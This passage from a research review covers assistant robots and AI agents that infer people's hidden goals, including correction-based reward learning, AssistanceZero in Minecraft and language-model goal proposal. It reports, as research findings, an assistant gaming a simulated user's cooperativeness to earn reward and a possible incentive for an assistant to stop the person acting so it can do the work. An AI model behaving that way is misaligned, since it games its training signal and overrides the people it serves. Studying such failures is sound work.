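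This is good evidence that the cautious rule keeps the robot from learning false lessons and does little harm when the reward set is adequate. The live tasks involved only the height and angle of the cup, so they did not directly test the case of a person who wants the arm to keep away from their body. The evidence on that case comes from the recorded data.

### Clumsy people and lucky fits

A person who wants the cup lower but accidentally pushes the arm 3 to the side while pushing it 1 down produces the same β̂, 0.11, as the person who wants the arm to keep away. The robot cannot tell from this push whether the person has made a clumsy correction it should learn from or has a wish it cannot represent. Several pushes might distinguish the two, since a clumsy person's errors should vary in direction while someone who wants the arm to keep away keeps pushing it the same way. But β̂ measures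 only how much effort was wasted, not its direction.

Something similar happened with the recorded demonstrations. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The best path by the robot's measure drops straight down and then slides along just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise, and the robot could not clearly identify the reward from it, but it could when it combined all 12.

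The opposite mistake can't be detected from a low β̂. If the person in the first example is leaning over the arm, they will push it straight down to get it away from themselves. β̂ will then be very high, and the robot will confidently learn to stay near the table. Bobu and colleagues produced a similar case by changing the person's starting position. People were again keeping the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths now also stayed well away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took a shorter route past the laptop, and including their demonstrations lowered the combined confidence again.

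More varied evidence helped in both cases, but a robot isn't guaranteed to get it. The researchers consider this their most serious limitation, and they expect it to get worse as reward sets grow, because a more expressive set is more likely to contain some reward that fits whatever the person does. A robot with a short list is more likely to lack the right reward, but it is also more likely to notice that the reward is missing. Likewise, the obedience test for missing features easily catches a robot with one feature but misses a robot with nine.

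A low estimate of β can also mean that the noisily rational model describes the person poorly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* shows a related problem with features the robot does have. Merker and colleagues give each feature i its own rationality value, so that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(Σi βi·θi·φi). The robot can learn only the product βi·θi from demonstrations, and for the laptop this product is zero whether the person does not care about it or cares but forgot about it. The robot can ask which is the case because the laptop is on its list of features, but it could not ask by name about something missing from that list.

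### What to do with an unexplained push

Learning less protects the robot's other weights, but the person still has to keep correcting the robot. The arm gives way while they push and then returns to its planned path, so they have to push again the next time it comes too close. The 2020 article suggests that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence in every listed reward is low. For a robot carrying out a task near a person, however, it suggests dismissing corrections that the robot cannot explain, which would make the robot least responsive when it has the poorest understanding of the person.

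Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, make the opposite choice. Their user steers an arm with a keyboard, and the robot blends in its own movements to help reach whichever known goal seems most likely. It estimates β from how much extra cost the user has run up compared with the best path to that goal, and the user's share of control is

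min(1, 1/β̂).

With a β̂ of 4, the user supplies a quarter of the movement and the robot the rest. At 1 or below, the user has full control. A comparison scheme instead set the robot's share of control from the probability of the most likely goal. As the arm headed for a goal the robot did not know, the probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, so that scheme would have taken all control away from the user. The confidence in both known goals stayed low throughout.

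Eleven people tried the system in a simulator. When the robot knew the goal, it helped about as well as a standard method of blending control. When the goal was a new place or a new skill (pouring from a cup), people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard method, which kept pulling them towards the wrong goal. But they did no better than without assistance, and they gave the robot low ratings. Ratings rose only after people had given five demonstrations of each new task and the robot had added it to its list of goals. For pouring, people then pressed fewer keys and moved the arm more efficiently than without assistance. Zurek and colleagues note that the robot could still mistake a very erratic user with a familiar goal for someone attempting a new one.

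A robot can defer to a person by handing back control. To do this, it only needs to detect that none of its rewards fits, so the true reward does not have to be in the reward set. This form of deference suits tasks that the person can do alone.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that moves a cup by itself has no controls to hand back, so it needs to learn the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help when β̂ falls below a threshold. The person responds with feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they hold the arm above the laptop and move it steadily away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat from other heights and in other directions.

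Each trace says that the feature gets weaker from start to finish, so any two points on it form a training example. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network φ learns from them through the formula

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) ),

and further examples push the network to give all the starting points similar values, and all the end points too. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it could not explain and learns from it in the usual way.

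The researchers compared this method with a network that learned the whole reward from full demonstrations. In three tasks on a real arm, each with one missing feature, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data they tried. They then asked 12 people to teach a simulated arm three features, using ten traces per feature. One feature was distance from a person, which was missing from the 2018 example. The participants' features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built from them also did better than rewards learned from expert demonstrations, although an expert supplied the corrections used to combine the features.

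The robot in these experiments starts with 27 numbers that give the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. It can learn a feature such as distance from a person because its input already includes the person's position. When Bobu and colleagues trained the network on positions and orientations together, it picked up accidental correlations, so their results use only one or the other, and somebody has to know which one the missing feature depends on. The person teaching the robot also has to know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people could do this for something as abstract as comfort.

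Later work changed what people teach the robot and when they teach it. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds a version in which people teach every feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learned from all three kinds of input did better than one using the feature-trace method whenever a feature was missing, although the teacher was a simulated human.

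A robot that adds a feature after every surprise may end up with features it does not need. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that has learned to avoid a laptop in one place and then finds it in another. None of the robot's features explains a push near the new position, so it checks whether an existing feature would have explained the same push at the old position. In the paper's simulation, the push would have reduced the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the robot moved its laptop feature to the new place. The robot asks for a new feature only if this check fails for all its existing features. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and in its basic form the robot must also know which object has moved.

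### Telling the robot in words

A push changes several features at once, but the person can explain in speech or writing which one they meant. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a robot that learned from pushes alone had an average squared error of 0.102 in its reward weights. Adding a comment reduced the error to 0.044. Language alone did equally well in this simple setting, partly because the language model's prompt also described the push.

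*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that uses typed corrections to change the list of features itself. Suppose a kitchen robot has features for its distance to the goal and to the fridge, and somebody warns it not to burn itself on the stove. A language model first adds distance to the stove as a feature and writes the code that measures it. It then widens this feature to cover all heat sources, so the robot also avoids the kettle, and removes the fridge feature. Demonstrations still determine how much each feature matters.

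In seven simulated cases, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. When the researchers ran each of FLEX's operations separately, the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6 per cent of trials when adding, 5.7 per cent when widening and 3.8 per cent when removing. Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above the add-only method for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences.

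FLEX does not need a list of features written in advance, but it still needs a description of the world. Its prompt includes every object in the scene with its position and properties, such as "metal" and "electronic" for a laptop. The model may widen a feature only by using the listed properties, and its code may refer only to objects and properties in the description. The sample description for the coffee task contains a laptop, a bowl and a phone, but no person. If a user typed that the arm should keep away from their body, the model would not be allowed to write that feature from this description.

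In all the studies with participants, from 2018 to 2026, the researchers also chose what people should want, and usually showed them the ideal path before they began. This let the researchers measure errors against a known reward, but it skipped the stage at which a person realises what the robot is missing, and it kept unusual wishes out of the tests. The FLEX paper says that its language model handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones, which are also the preferences designers are most likely to leave off a list.

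## A Minecraft assistant with 10^400 possible goals

The robots described so far chose among short lists of goals or weighed a handful of features, so their behaviour does not show whether an assistant could cope with a very large reward set. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the strongest test of this with AssistanceZero, a program that helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The program has to work out which house the person wants from more than 10^400 possibilities.

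### The task and the number of goals

The person and the assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although the rules allow only a small fraction of them at any moment. Only the person can see the target house. The two have no way to talk, so the assistant has to learn about the house from what the person builds and breaks.

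The reward parameter θ is the target house itself, block by block. The reward depends on the edit distance d, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state into the target:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s is the state before the two players act and s′ the state afterwards. A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign, but its text makes the intended rule clear.)

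In the paper's appendix, a house must have a one-block gap on every side, so it can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8, or 576 locations. If each location could hold any of the ten types, there would be 10^576 possible houses. Laidlaw and colleagues don't show how they got their lower figure of 10^400, which corresponds to about five choices at each of the 576 locations, or ten choices at each of 400.

The 10^400 figure counts arrangements of blocks, most of which look nothing like a house. The houses in the experiment came from a collection of only 2,586, which Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) gathered for *CraftAssist* by asking people recruited online to build a house in 30 minutes with no further guidance. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses that were up to twice the permitted size and split the collection into training and test sets.

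Identifying one of 2,586 equally likely houses takes about 11 bits of information, while identifying one of 10^400 equally likely arrangements takes about 1,330. The difficulty of guessing a new house lies somewhere in between. The assistant has not seen the house before, but people's houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

### Predicting blocks instead of houses

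The usual method is to average the reward of each action over every θ, which here would mean summing 10^400 terms. AssistanceZero avoids this calculation because the edit distance is a sum over locations. To compute the expected immediate reward for placing a stone block, the assistant needs to know only how likely stone is at that location. If its network gives stone a probability of 0.7 and air 0.3, the expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

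The network therefore outputs a probability for each of the ten block types at each of the grid's 1,100 locations, 11,000 numbers in all, rather than listing possible houses. Its last step, a softmax function, gives every block type a probability above zero, so every arrangement of the ten types has some probability and the reward set covers any target the game can contain.

This also means the assistant can help without identifying the goal. Suppose it gives the correct block a probability of 0.9 at each of 576 locations, independently. The probability that its best guess is right everywhere is 0.9^576, or about 4 in 10^27, but it expects to get about 518 blocks right. In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, by contrast, the pair earned nothing unless they completed the person's recipe. Some of AssistanceZero's success therefore comes from being rewarded block by block. A task with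 as many goals but an all-or-nothing reward could be much harder.

Separate probabilities for each location can't directly represent a belief such as "the walls are either all stone or all wood". The network compensates by recalculating every prediction after each action. If the person places one stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

Besides predicting the house, the assistant has to decide what to do. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so it can compute the result of each move and check whether it wins. The assistant isn't told which house to build or what the person will do next, so its network predicts both. The network also suggests promising actions and estimates the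 total future reward.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. From the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of a in earlier rounds, π is the network's own suggestion, N counts how often the search has passed through h or tried a there, and c sets how much it explores.
2. It draws a human action at random from the network's predictions.
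3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward from the predicted blocks.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not examined before, asks the network how good that situation is, and updates the averages along the path.

During training, the search runs 100 rounds before each action. The network learns to suggest the actions that the search favoured and to predict the actual rewards, target blocks and human actions. The network tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

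No theorem guarantees how well AssistanceZero works. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have guarantees, but their running time is polynomial in the number of hidden states, so they are too slow to run when that number is 10^400. AssistanceZero depends on the goals having a structure that a network can learn.

### Results with simulated people

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. They tested each assistant in 1,000 games on houses from the test set, with a simulated builder that imitated recordings of real people.

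| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5% |

PPO easily built a house when it could see the goal, so hiding the goal caused the failure. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward signal was too noisy. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to place almost none. The best version of PPO received reward only for its own actions, which made learning easier but changed the objective. They warn that an assistant trained this way could have an incentive to stop the person from acting so it could do the work itself.

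One variant of PPO also learned to predict the target house, but it built only 2.8 per cent, less than the best version that didn't. So learning to predict the goal was not enough by itself. AssistanceZero also used its predictions to plan by search. It needed the search only during training, and still built 27.3 per cent when it acted on the network's output alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the published settings have AssistanceZero training on about 8.2 million steps of play and the PPO assistant on about 4.9 million.

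The assistants' performance also depended on the human model they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people. Two of them pursued only reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational model. After five minutes, these two had completed 96 and 97 per cent of the house, while real people had completed 42 per cent. The assistants that trained with them also did worst overall when paired with the other simulated people. All the assistants faced the same kind of goals, so a poor human model hurt performance even though the reward set was complete.

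For the simulated builder, the researchers chose a model that combines search with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. The model had completed 44 per cent of the house after five minutes. Working with this builder, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

The study with real people had 16 participants, each with a different house from the test set. After a practice round, they built the same house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human player, and with an assistant trained by imitation, first on 10,000 simulated games and then on recordings of an expert helper. Nobody told the participants which assistant they had, and the human expert could not see the target house.

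| Assistant | Helpfulness from 1 to 5 (mean and 90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). The test was fairly lenient and the group small, but the direction of the effect matches the much larger simulations. The imitation assistant was a weak comparison in one respect, because its examples of expert help came from only nine games, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to improve it.

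In one video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the person outlines a foundation and the assistant digs out the middle, which requires little knowledge of the house. In another, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too tall. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. This is a form of deference, since a single correction changes what the assistant does across a whole wall. The study did not test whether the assistant would stop altogether if someone wanted it to.

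### New houses of a familiar form

These results show that an assistant can give useful help without a short list of goals. They also weaken the suspicion that toy agents succeed only because a designer picked a few goals that the agent can tell apart after one move. Crowd workers built the houses for a different project, and the assistant was tested on houses it had never seen.

The experiment did not test what happens without coverage. Each test house was a new goal, but it was still an arrangement of the same ten block types in the same grid, scored by the same formula. A goal of a new form would need a different kind of θ or a different reward formula, and enlarging the set from ten goals to 10^400 added no such goals.

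Even the crowd's houses had to fit the designers' format before they could become goals. Laidlaw and colleagues note that many of the houses were much larger than their grid allows. Their game also has only ten block types, whereas the builders, according to Gray and colleagues, could choose from hundreds, including several kinds of wood and stone. Somebody who cared about the difference between two similar woods might find only one in the game.

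| What the person wants | Can a target house represent it? |
|---|---|
| Walls one block lower | Yes |
| A shape unlike any in the training set | Yes, but the network may consider it very unlikely |
| A material outside the ten types | No |
| Any roof that matches the walls | No, because θ specifies one exact roof |
| The walls finished before the roof is started | No, because the formula ignores the order |
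| To build the roof without help | No, because the formula ignores who places each block |

The unusual shape is the mildest of these problems. Like the soup with a prior of 0.01, it can still gain probability, because each block the person places reveals part of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues did not remove any type of house from the training set, so their results don't show how quickly help declines as houses become less familiar.

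### Somebody who wants to build the roof

Suppose the roof has 40 blocks, and that placing each one herself is worth an extra 0.5 to the person. By her standards, the roof is worth 60 if she builds it and 40 if the assistant does. The reward formula gives 40 in both cases. Training also discounts later rewards, so a block placed 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one placed immediately. Helping with the roof therefore earns the assistant more reward, because two builders finish sooner than one. The assistant does this in one of the project's videos, where it watches a person start a roof and continues building it while they work elsewhere. Most builders would probably be grateful, but the person in this example would lose work she was looking forward to doing herself.

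She can't tell the assistant to leave the roof alone, so she might break one of its blocks. Say the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the block belongs there. Somebody who wanted the block would break it with a probability of 0.02, by accident, and somebody who did not want it would break it with a probability of 0.6. The probability that it belongs falls to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.23.

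The assistant may now break the neighbouring blocks too, as it did with the walls. The person then puts the same block back. If the two likelihoods are reversed for this action, the probability returns to 0.9 and the assistant resumes work on the roof. AssistanceZero's network only approximates this kind of calculation, and repeated exchanges like this might affect it in other ways. But it can use her actions only as evidence about which blocks she wants, and removing a block and then replacing it gives no net evidence about that.

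The designers could add one more number to θ for each location, recording whether the person wants to place that block herself. For a house of 576 locations, this would multiply the number of possible goals by 2^576, or about 10^173, but the network would need only one extra output per location, so the number of goals doesn't prevent a solution. However, the designers would first have to think of the wish, then change the reward formula and find or simulate builders who differed in how much they wanted to do themselves.

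In the survey, Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants whether they preferred building with the assistant to building alone, but the reward that trained the assistant included nothing about this preference.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, that assistants trained on an inferred reward often finish the task instead of helping the person do it. They trained a coding assistant to increase the person's empowerment, meaning their ability to bring about the changes they want, which requires no list of goals. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong comparison assistant 78 per cent of the time (p = 0.015), and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. In Minecraft, such an assistant might leave more of the roof to the player, but it can aim to leave people in control without knowing that this player enjoys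 building roofs and would gladly hand over the foundation.

### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language-model assistants in the same way. Chat messages would replace moves, and θ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large curated collection. One language model would play a person with that task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of test cases that the code must pass, some of them hidden from the simulated person.

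They expect the assistant to have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation and on a task it did not know at the start. They also expect it to have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated person would not fool a judge with the task description.

Describing goals in language removes much of the grid's limit. A description can include that a person wants to write the last paragraph alone, or would be happy with any of several endings. The assistant also would not be limited to the tasks in the collection, just as AssistanceZero was not limited to its training houses. But a wish can affect training only if it appears in the description, influences what the simulated person does, and factors into the judge's assessment. A collection of tasks is likely to describe results in more detail than how people want to reach them.

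Test cases are the narrowest version of the proposal. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) pairs hard programming problems with simulated developers who have their own preferences about explanations, code structure, documentation and tools. For 46 of its 100 problems, two recent OpenAI models had both written code in earlier trials that passed the tests but left one of the developer's needs unmet. The researchers picked the problems partly for this reason, so the results show that this failure happens but not how common it is.

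Work since then has stayed close to the original recipe. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, a company announcement, presents an open-source demonstration based on AssistanceZero, again with a house as the example of a hidden goal. The closest successor in language is *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which defines a conversational assistance game with a hidden intent θ and the reward

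R = G(s, θ) − C(a_user, a_agent).

G is the value of the final result to somebody with that intent, and C is the cost of what the user and the agent do along the way. Counting the user's effort improves on the house-building reward. But C does not depend on θ, so an action has the same cost for every user. The reward can represent somebody who enjoys doing part of the work only if G depends on how the conversation reached its result.

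Other systems from 2026 differ in where the intents come from. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, while *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write an intent for each conversation. The second paper evaluates its assistants on 1,024 tasks, each with a fixed checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a complete specification and withholds parts of it, so the assistant learns to ask for them. The paper then tests the result with users, but in training, everything the assistant had to discover was already in a written specification.

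Even a complete list does not make the conversation easy. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people played the assistant and questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns. They then ranked 15 products and put the one the shopper wanted at the top in 48 per cent of sessions, compared with about 7 per cent expected from guessing.

The assistant can also learn bad habits from the simulated user. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the assistant learned to ask whether the user wanted to add anything else, because the cooperative simulated user would then reveal the next part of its hidden instruction. The habit earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions, so the researchers made the simulated user stricter during training. For the main evaluation, they told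 the simulated user not to invent anything missing from its instruction and, if asked about such a detail, to reply that it did not remember. This keeps the test fair, but an assistant that asks a sensible question about an unlisted wish learns nothing from the answer.

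## Assistants that use language models to propose goals

AssistanceZero handled an enormous set of goals by predicting a house one block at a time. Most everyday tasks have no grid of blocks to predict, so several research groups have a large language model write candidate goals in ordinary words while the agent is helping. The agent keeps a handful of candidates at a time and adds or drops some when the person does or says something new.

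*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to how people infer each other's intentions. It models people guessing which word somebody is spelling with lettered blocks. The model proposes words using statistics about which parts often occur together, then weighs the proposals by Bayesian inference. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. It also explained why misleading early blocks send people towards the wrong word.

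The kitchen agent with only tea and coffee on its list could never consider soup, even when the person took out a stockpot. An agent that uses a language model to propose goals may start with the same two drinks, but after the person takes out the stockpot, the model can add soup to the candidates. The agent then updates the probability of soup as it does for the other goals. A remark about being hungry could have the same effect.

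### Goals that change during a conversation

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, rewrite the definition of the assistance game to allow for this. In the 2016 game, the person has one reward parameter θ, fixed from the start. In an open-universe game, the person has a changing set of them, and the agent does not know how many there are. The transition rule gives the probability of the next set as well as the next state of the world. In the experiments each θ is a goal, and the reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. Somebody who starts out wanting cake ingredients might later want a vanilla cake for twelve people, with no dairy. (By this formula, avoiding dairy counts for exactly as much as the flavour.)

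Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), repeats four steps:

1. A language model chooses what to do next, such as searching the shop, changing the basket or asking a question.
2. It reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals, with at most eight goals in each.
3. It compares pairs of sets and picks the one that better represents what the person wants.
4. The agent drops sets that keep losing and acts on sets that reliably win.

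A clear win or loss counts for 2 points and a tie for 1. With W points from wins and L from losses, the estimated win rate is (W + 1) / (W + L + 2). The agent acts on a set once this rate reaches 0.85 and the estimate is precise enough. Three clear wins are enough, since they give a rate of 7/8, or 0.875, but a set with one clear loss needs eight clear wins. In a simpler version, the model names the most likely set.

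Because the comparisons are relative, a wrong set can rank first if the others are worse. GOOD has two protections against this. The model can rate both sets as unlikely, which counts against both, and a permanent placeholder stands for any goal not yet among the candidates. When the placeholder ranks above every candidate, the agent has a reason to keep asking questions. The kitchen robots with hand-written lists had no such placeholder.

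Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on chores in a simulated home, and a later version of the paper adds writing and repairing Python code. A language model played each user from a written profile, with instructions not to reveal everything at once. One shopper was allergic to nuts and loved lemon cake, and another chose food by tarot readings. The main baseline used the whole conversation but kept no explicit goals. Another language model scored the results as percentages, and people recruited online scored some of the same runs.

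| Task and method | Score from people | Score from language model |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, no explicit goals | 65% | 76% |
| Groceries, GOOD with comparisons | 75% | 82% |
| Groceries, simpler GOOD | 77% | 84% |
| Chores, no explicit goals | 44% | 29% |
| Chores, GOOD with comparisons | 63% | 76% |
| Chores, simpler GOOD | 62% | 48% |

Keeping explicit goals helped in both settings, especially with chores, where the baseline often got stuck repeating useless actions after a long conversation. The paper reports correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between the two kinds of score, but the three averages for each task are enough to reproduce those figures, so they are weak evidence that people and the model agreed on any particular basket. GOOD was slower than the baseline. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, its simpler version took 43 minutes per shopping trip, compared with under 4 for the baseline,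 and scored no higher.

The later version scores each basket against lists of ingredients. Essential items make up 40 per cent of the score, useful ones 20, extras 10 and the absence of forbidden items 30. A basket with one forbidden item still gets 3 out of 10 on that last part. For the shopper with the nut allergy, an otherwise perfect basket with a bag of almonds would score 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.9 = 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10. The basket for a shopper who avoids gluten loses points for nuts, which his profile doesn't mention. The agent could propose any goal, but this scheme rewards only what the researchers expected each shopper to want.

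### The same kitchen with and without a list

GOOD learns from what people say. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, present BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), which also learns from what they do. A cook states a loose preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and then takes turns with the robot. After each of the cook's actions, a language model sums up the interaction in a sentence and revises a ranked list of plausible dishes, removing those that the new evidence no longer supports. The robot then looks a few steps ahead and scores each possible action a:

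S(a) = Σg wg · Fg(a) + Σl wl · Fl(a).

Fg(a) measures how strongly the dish g calls for the action a, Fl(a) does the same for a stated preference l, and the w's are weights. The second sum partly protects the robot when the model has not proposed the right dish. For example, if the cook has asked for something healthy, fruit still scores better than chocolate.

The robot asks a question when

H > C · log n, where H = −Σg p(g) · log p(g).

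H is the robot's uncertainty over its n candidate dishes, and C is the cost of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. The rule divides H by its maximum, log n, and compares the result with C. The result is 100 per cent for four equally likely dishes. If one dish has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 12 per cent, and the robot would keep quiet if C were 0.3. H measures only uncertainty among the proposed dishes, so the robot would also keep quiet if it were 97 per cent sure of a wrong dish and the right one was not among the candidates.

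Ghose and colleagues tested the same cooking task in a closed case, where the robot had a list of 30 recipes, and an open case, where it had no list. The table gives averages over 967 simulated runs, with the open case before the slash and the closed case after it. All four methods use a small language model, and the recipes take 22.7 steps on average.

| Method | Wrong steps | Right goal ranked first | Right goal in top three |
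|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 13.1 / 6.2 | 56% / 54% | 87% / 84% |
| GOOD | 13.4 / 5.0 | 57% / 49% | 90% / 82% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 / 1.9 | 58% / 63% | 98% / 89% |
| BALI with questions | 4.1 / 1.6 | 75% / 64% | 99% / 90% |

Every method made at least twice as many wrong steps without the list. A larger language model reduced BALI's wrong steps without the list to 3.1, still well above its result with the list. When BALI also had a set of ways to cook each recipe, its wrong steps fell to 0.12, and to zero when it could ask questions. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a short, correct list improves an assistant's help.

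The advantage depends on the list including the recipe the cook wants to make. It always did, because the simulated cook made one of the same 30 recipes in both cases. The experiment therefore shows what a robot loses by giving up a complete list, but not what it gains by giving up an incomplete one. The open robot might have done better with a cook who wanted something not on the list, such as a parfait with only nuts. The stated preferences also favoured familiar dishes, because a language model wrote them with the 30 recipes as examples.

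The guessing scores are harder to interpret than the figures for wrong steps. All four methods had the right dish in their top three more often without the list, perhaps because a dish described in free wording is easier to count as a match. The timing figures also conflict with the accuracy figures. With questions, the open robot's last wrong guess reportedly came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through, yet its top guess was wrong more than a fifth of the time.

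Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm and members of their research group. One participant asked for something healthy and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and inferred from the answer that it should help with a salad. Another participant asked for something quick and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in.

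*WoRD* (2026) comes closer to the missing experiment, though its programs only infer a person's destination from their movement. In 200 episodes, the paper removed the true destination from the candidates, so that no candidate explained the movement. Programs with hand-specified reference paths were confidently wrong, because they ruled out the off-path candidates completely and put all their probability on the one that remained. The paper's own learned method was the least confident, which is better when every candidate is wrong.

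### A robot arm that revises its list

The arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* moves mainly as a person steers it with a joystick, and adds some movement of its own when it has inferred a likely goal. The system is a particle filter, a standard way to track something hidden by keeping a set of weighted guesses, called particles. Here each particle is a goal, such as opening the oven. Two rules govern the filter:

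w_new(i) ∝ P(a | s, θi) · w_old(i),

G_new ~ f(s, G_old, w_old).

The first rule is Bayes' rule, which reweights each goal θi by how well it explains the person's joystick movement a. The second rule draws a new set of goals, G, based on the present situation and the old goals and weights. A fixed list is the special case in which the system draws a set once, at the start, and then uses only the first rule. Otherwise, the set keeps changing. For example, putting food in the oven can become a candidate goal once the person has opened it.

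A language model does the drawing. It makes many proposals in parallel, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. To decide when it has enough, it estimates

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals),

and stops at 0.95. If 2 of 40 proposals are one-offs, the estimate is exactly 0.95. Each goal's starting weight is its share of the accepted proposals.

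Coverage means something different here than elsewhere in this report. The formula estimates the chance that the model's next proposal will repeat an earlier one, and that chance can be close to 100 per cent even if the person's goal is not among the proposals. Suppose each proposal has a 1 per cent chance of naming a particular unusual goal. In 40 proposals, that goal has about a 33 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but only a 6 per cent chance of appearing at least twice. The system removes goals that appeared only once, so it will usually drop an unusual goal even when the model has proposed it.

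The arm has another way to handle a goal that is missing from its candidates. It compares the direction of the joystick with the direction it would move for each candidate. If the two differ by more than 90 degrees for every candidate, it selects no goal and returns full control to the person. The language model then takes this failure into account in its next proposals. Like the keyboard-controlled arm that estimated its own confidence, this arm can defer to the person without identifying their goal.

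A limit of 90 degrees is loose, however. Suppose somebody reaches for a cloth that is not among the candidates, moving at 60 degrees to the path to the oven and 90 degrees to the path to the sink. The likelihood in the first rule is proportional to exp(β · (cosine of the angle + 1)). With β = 2, each update multiplies the odds on the oven by about 2.7, so two updates raise its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. The arm starts helping above 80 per cent, so it would pull towards the oven. This does little harm, because the arm contributes only a tenth of the blended movement and the person can easily override it.

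Twelve people used the arm for tasks in three scenes. They tried the particle filter and three alternatives: steering unaided, a pretrained controller that they told their goal aloud, and a system that picked one inferred goal and carried it out automatically. In the two scenes where the researchers had supplied relevant skills, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less time than the other two forms of assistance. In the scene without such skills, people had to steer through the whole task on their first attempt. The particle filter system learned from those movements, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded with it, compared with about two thirds with the pretrained controller.

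People succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered unaided, but they spent less time using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter. The arm started without a list of goals, but the researchers chose the tasks, so the study did not show how the arm would handle goals that people chose themselves.

### Training a model to propose better goals

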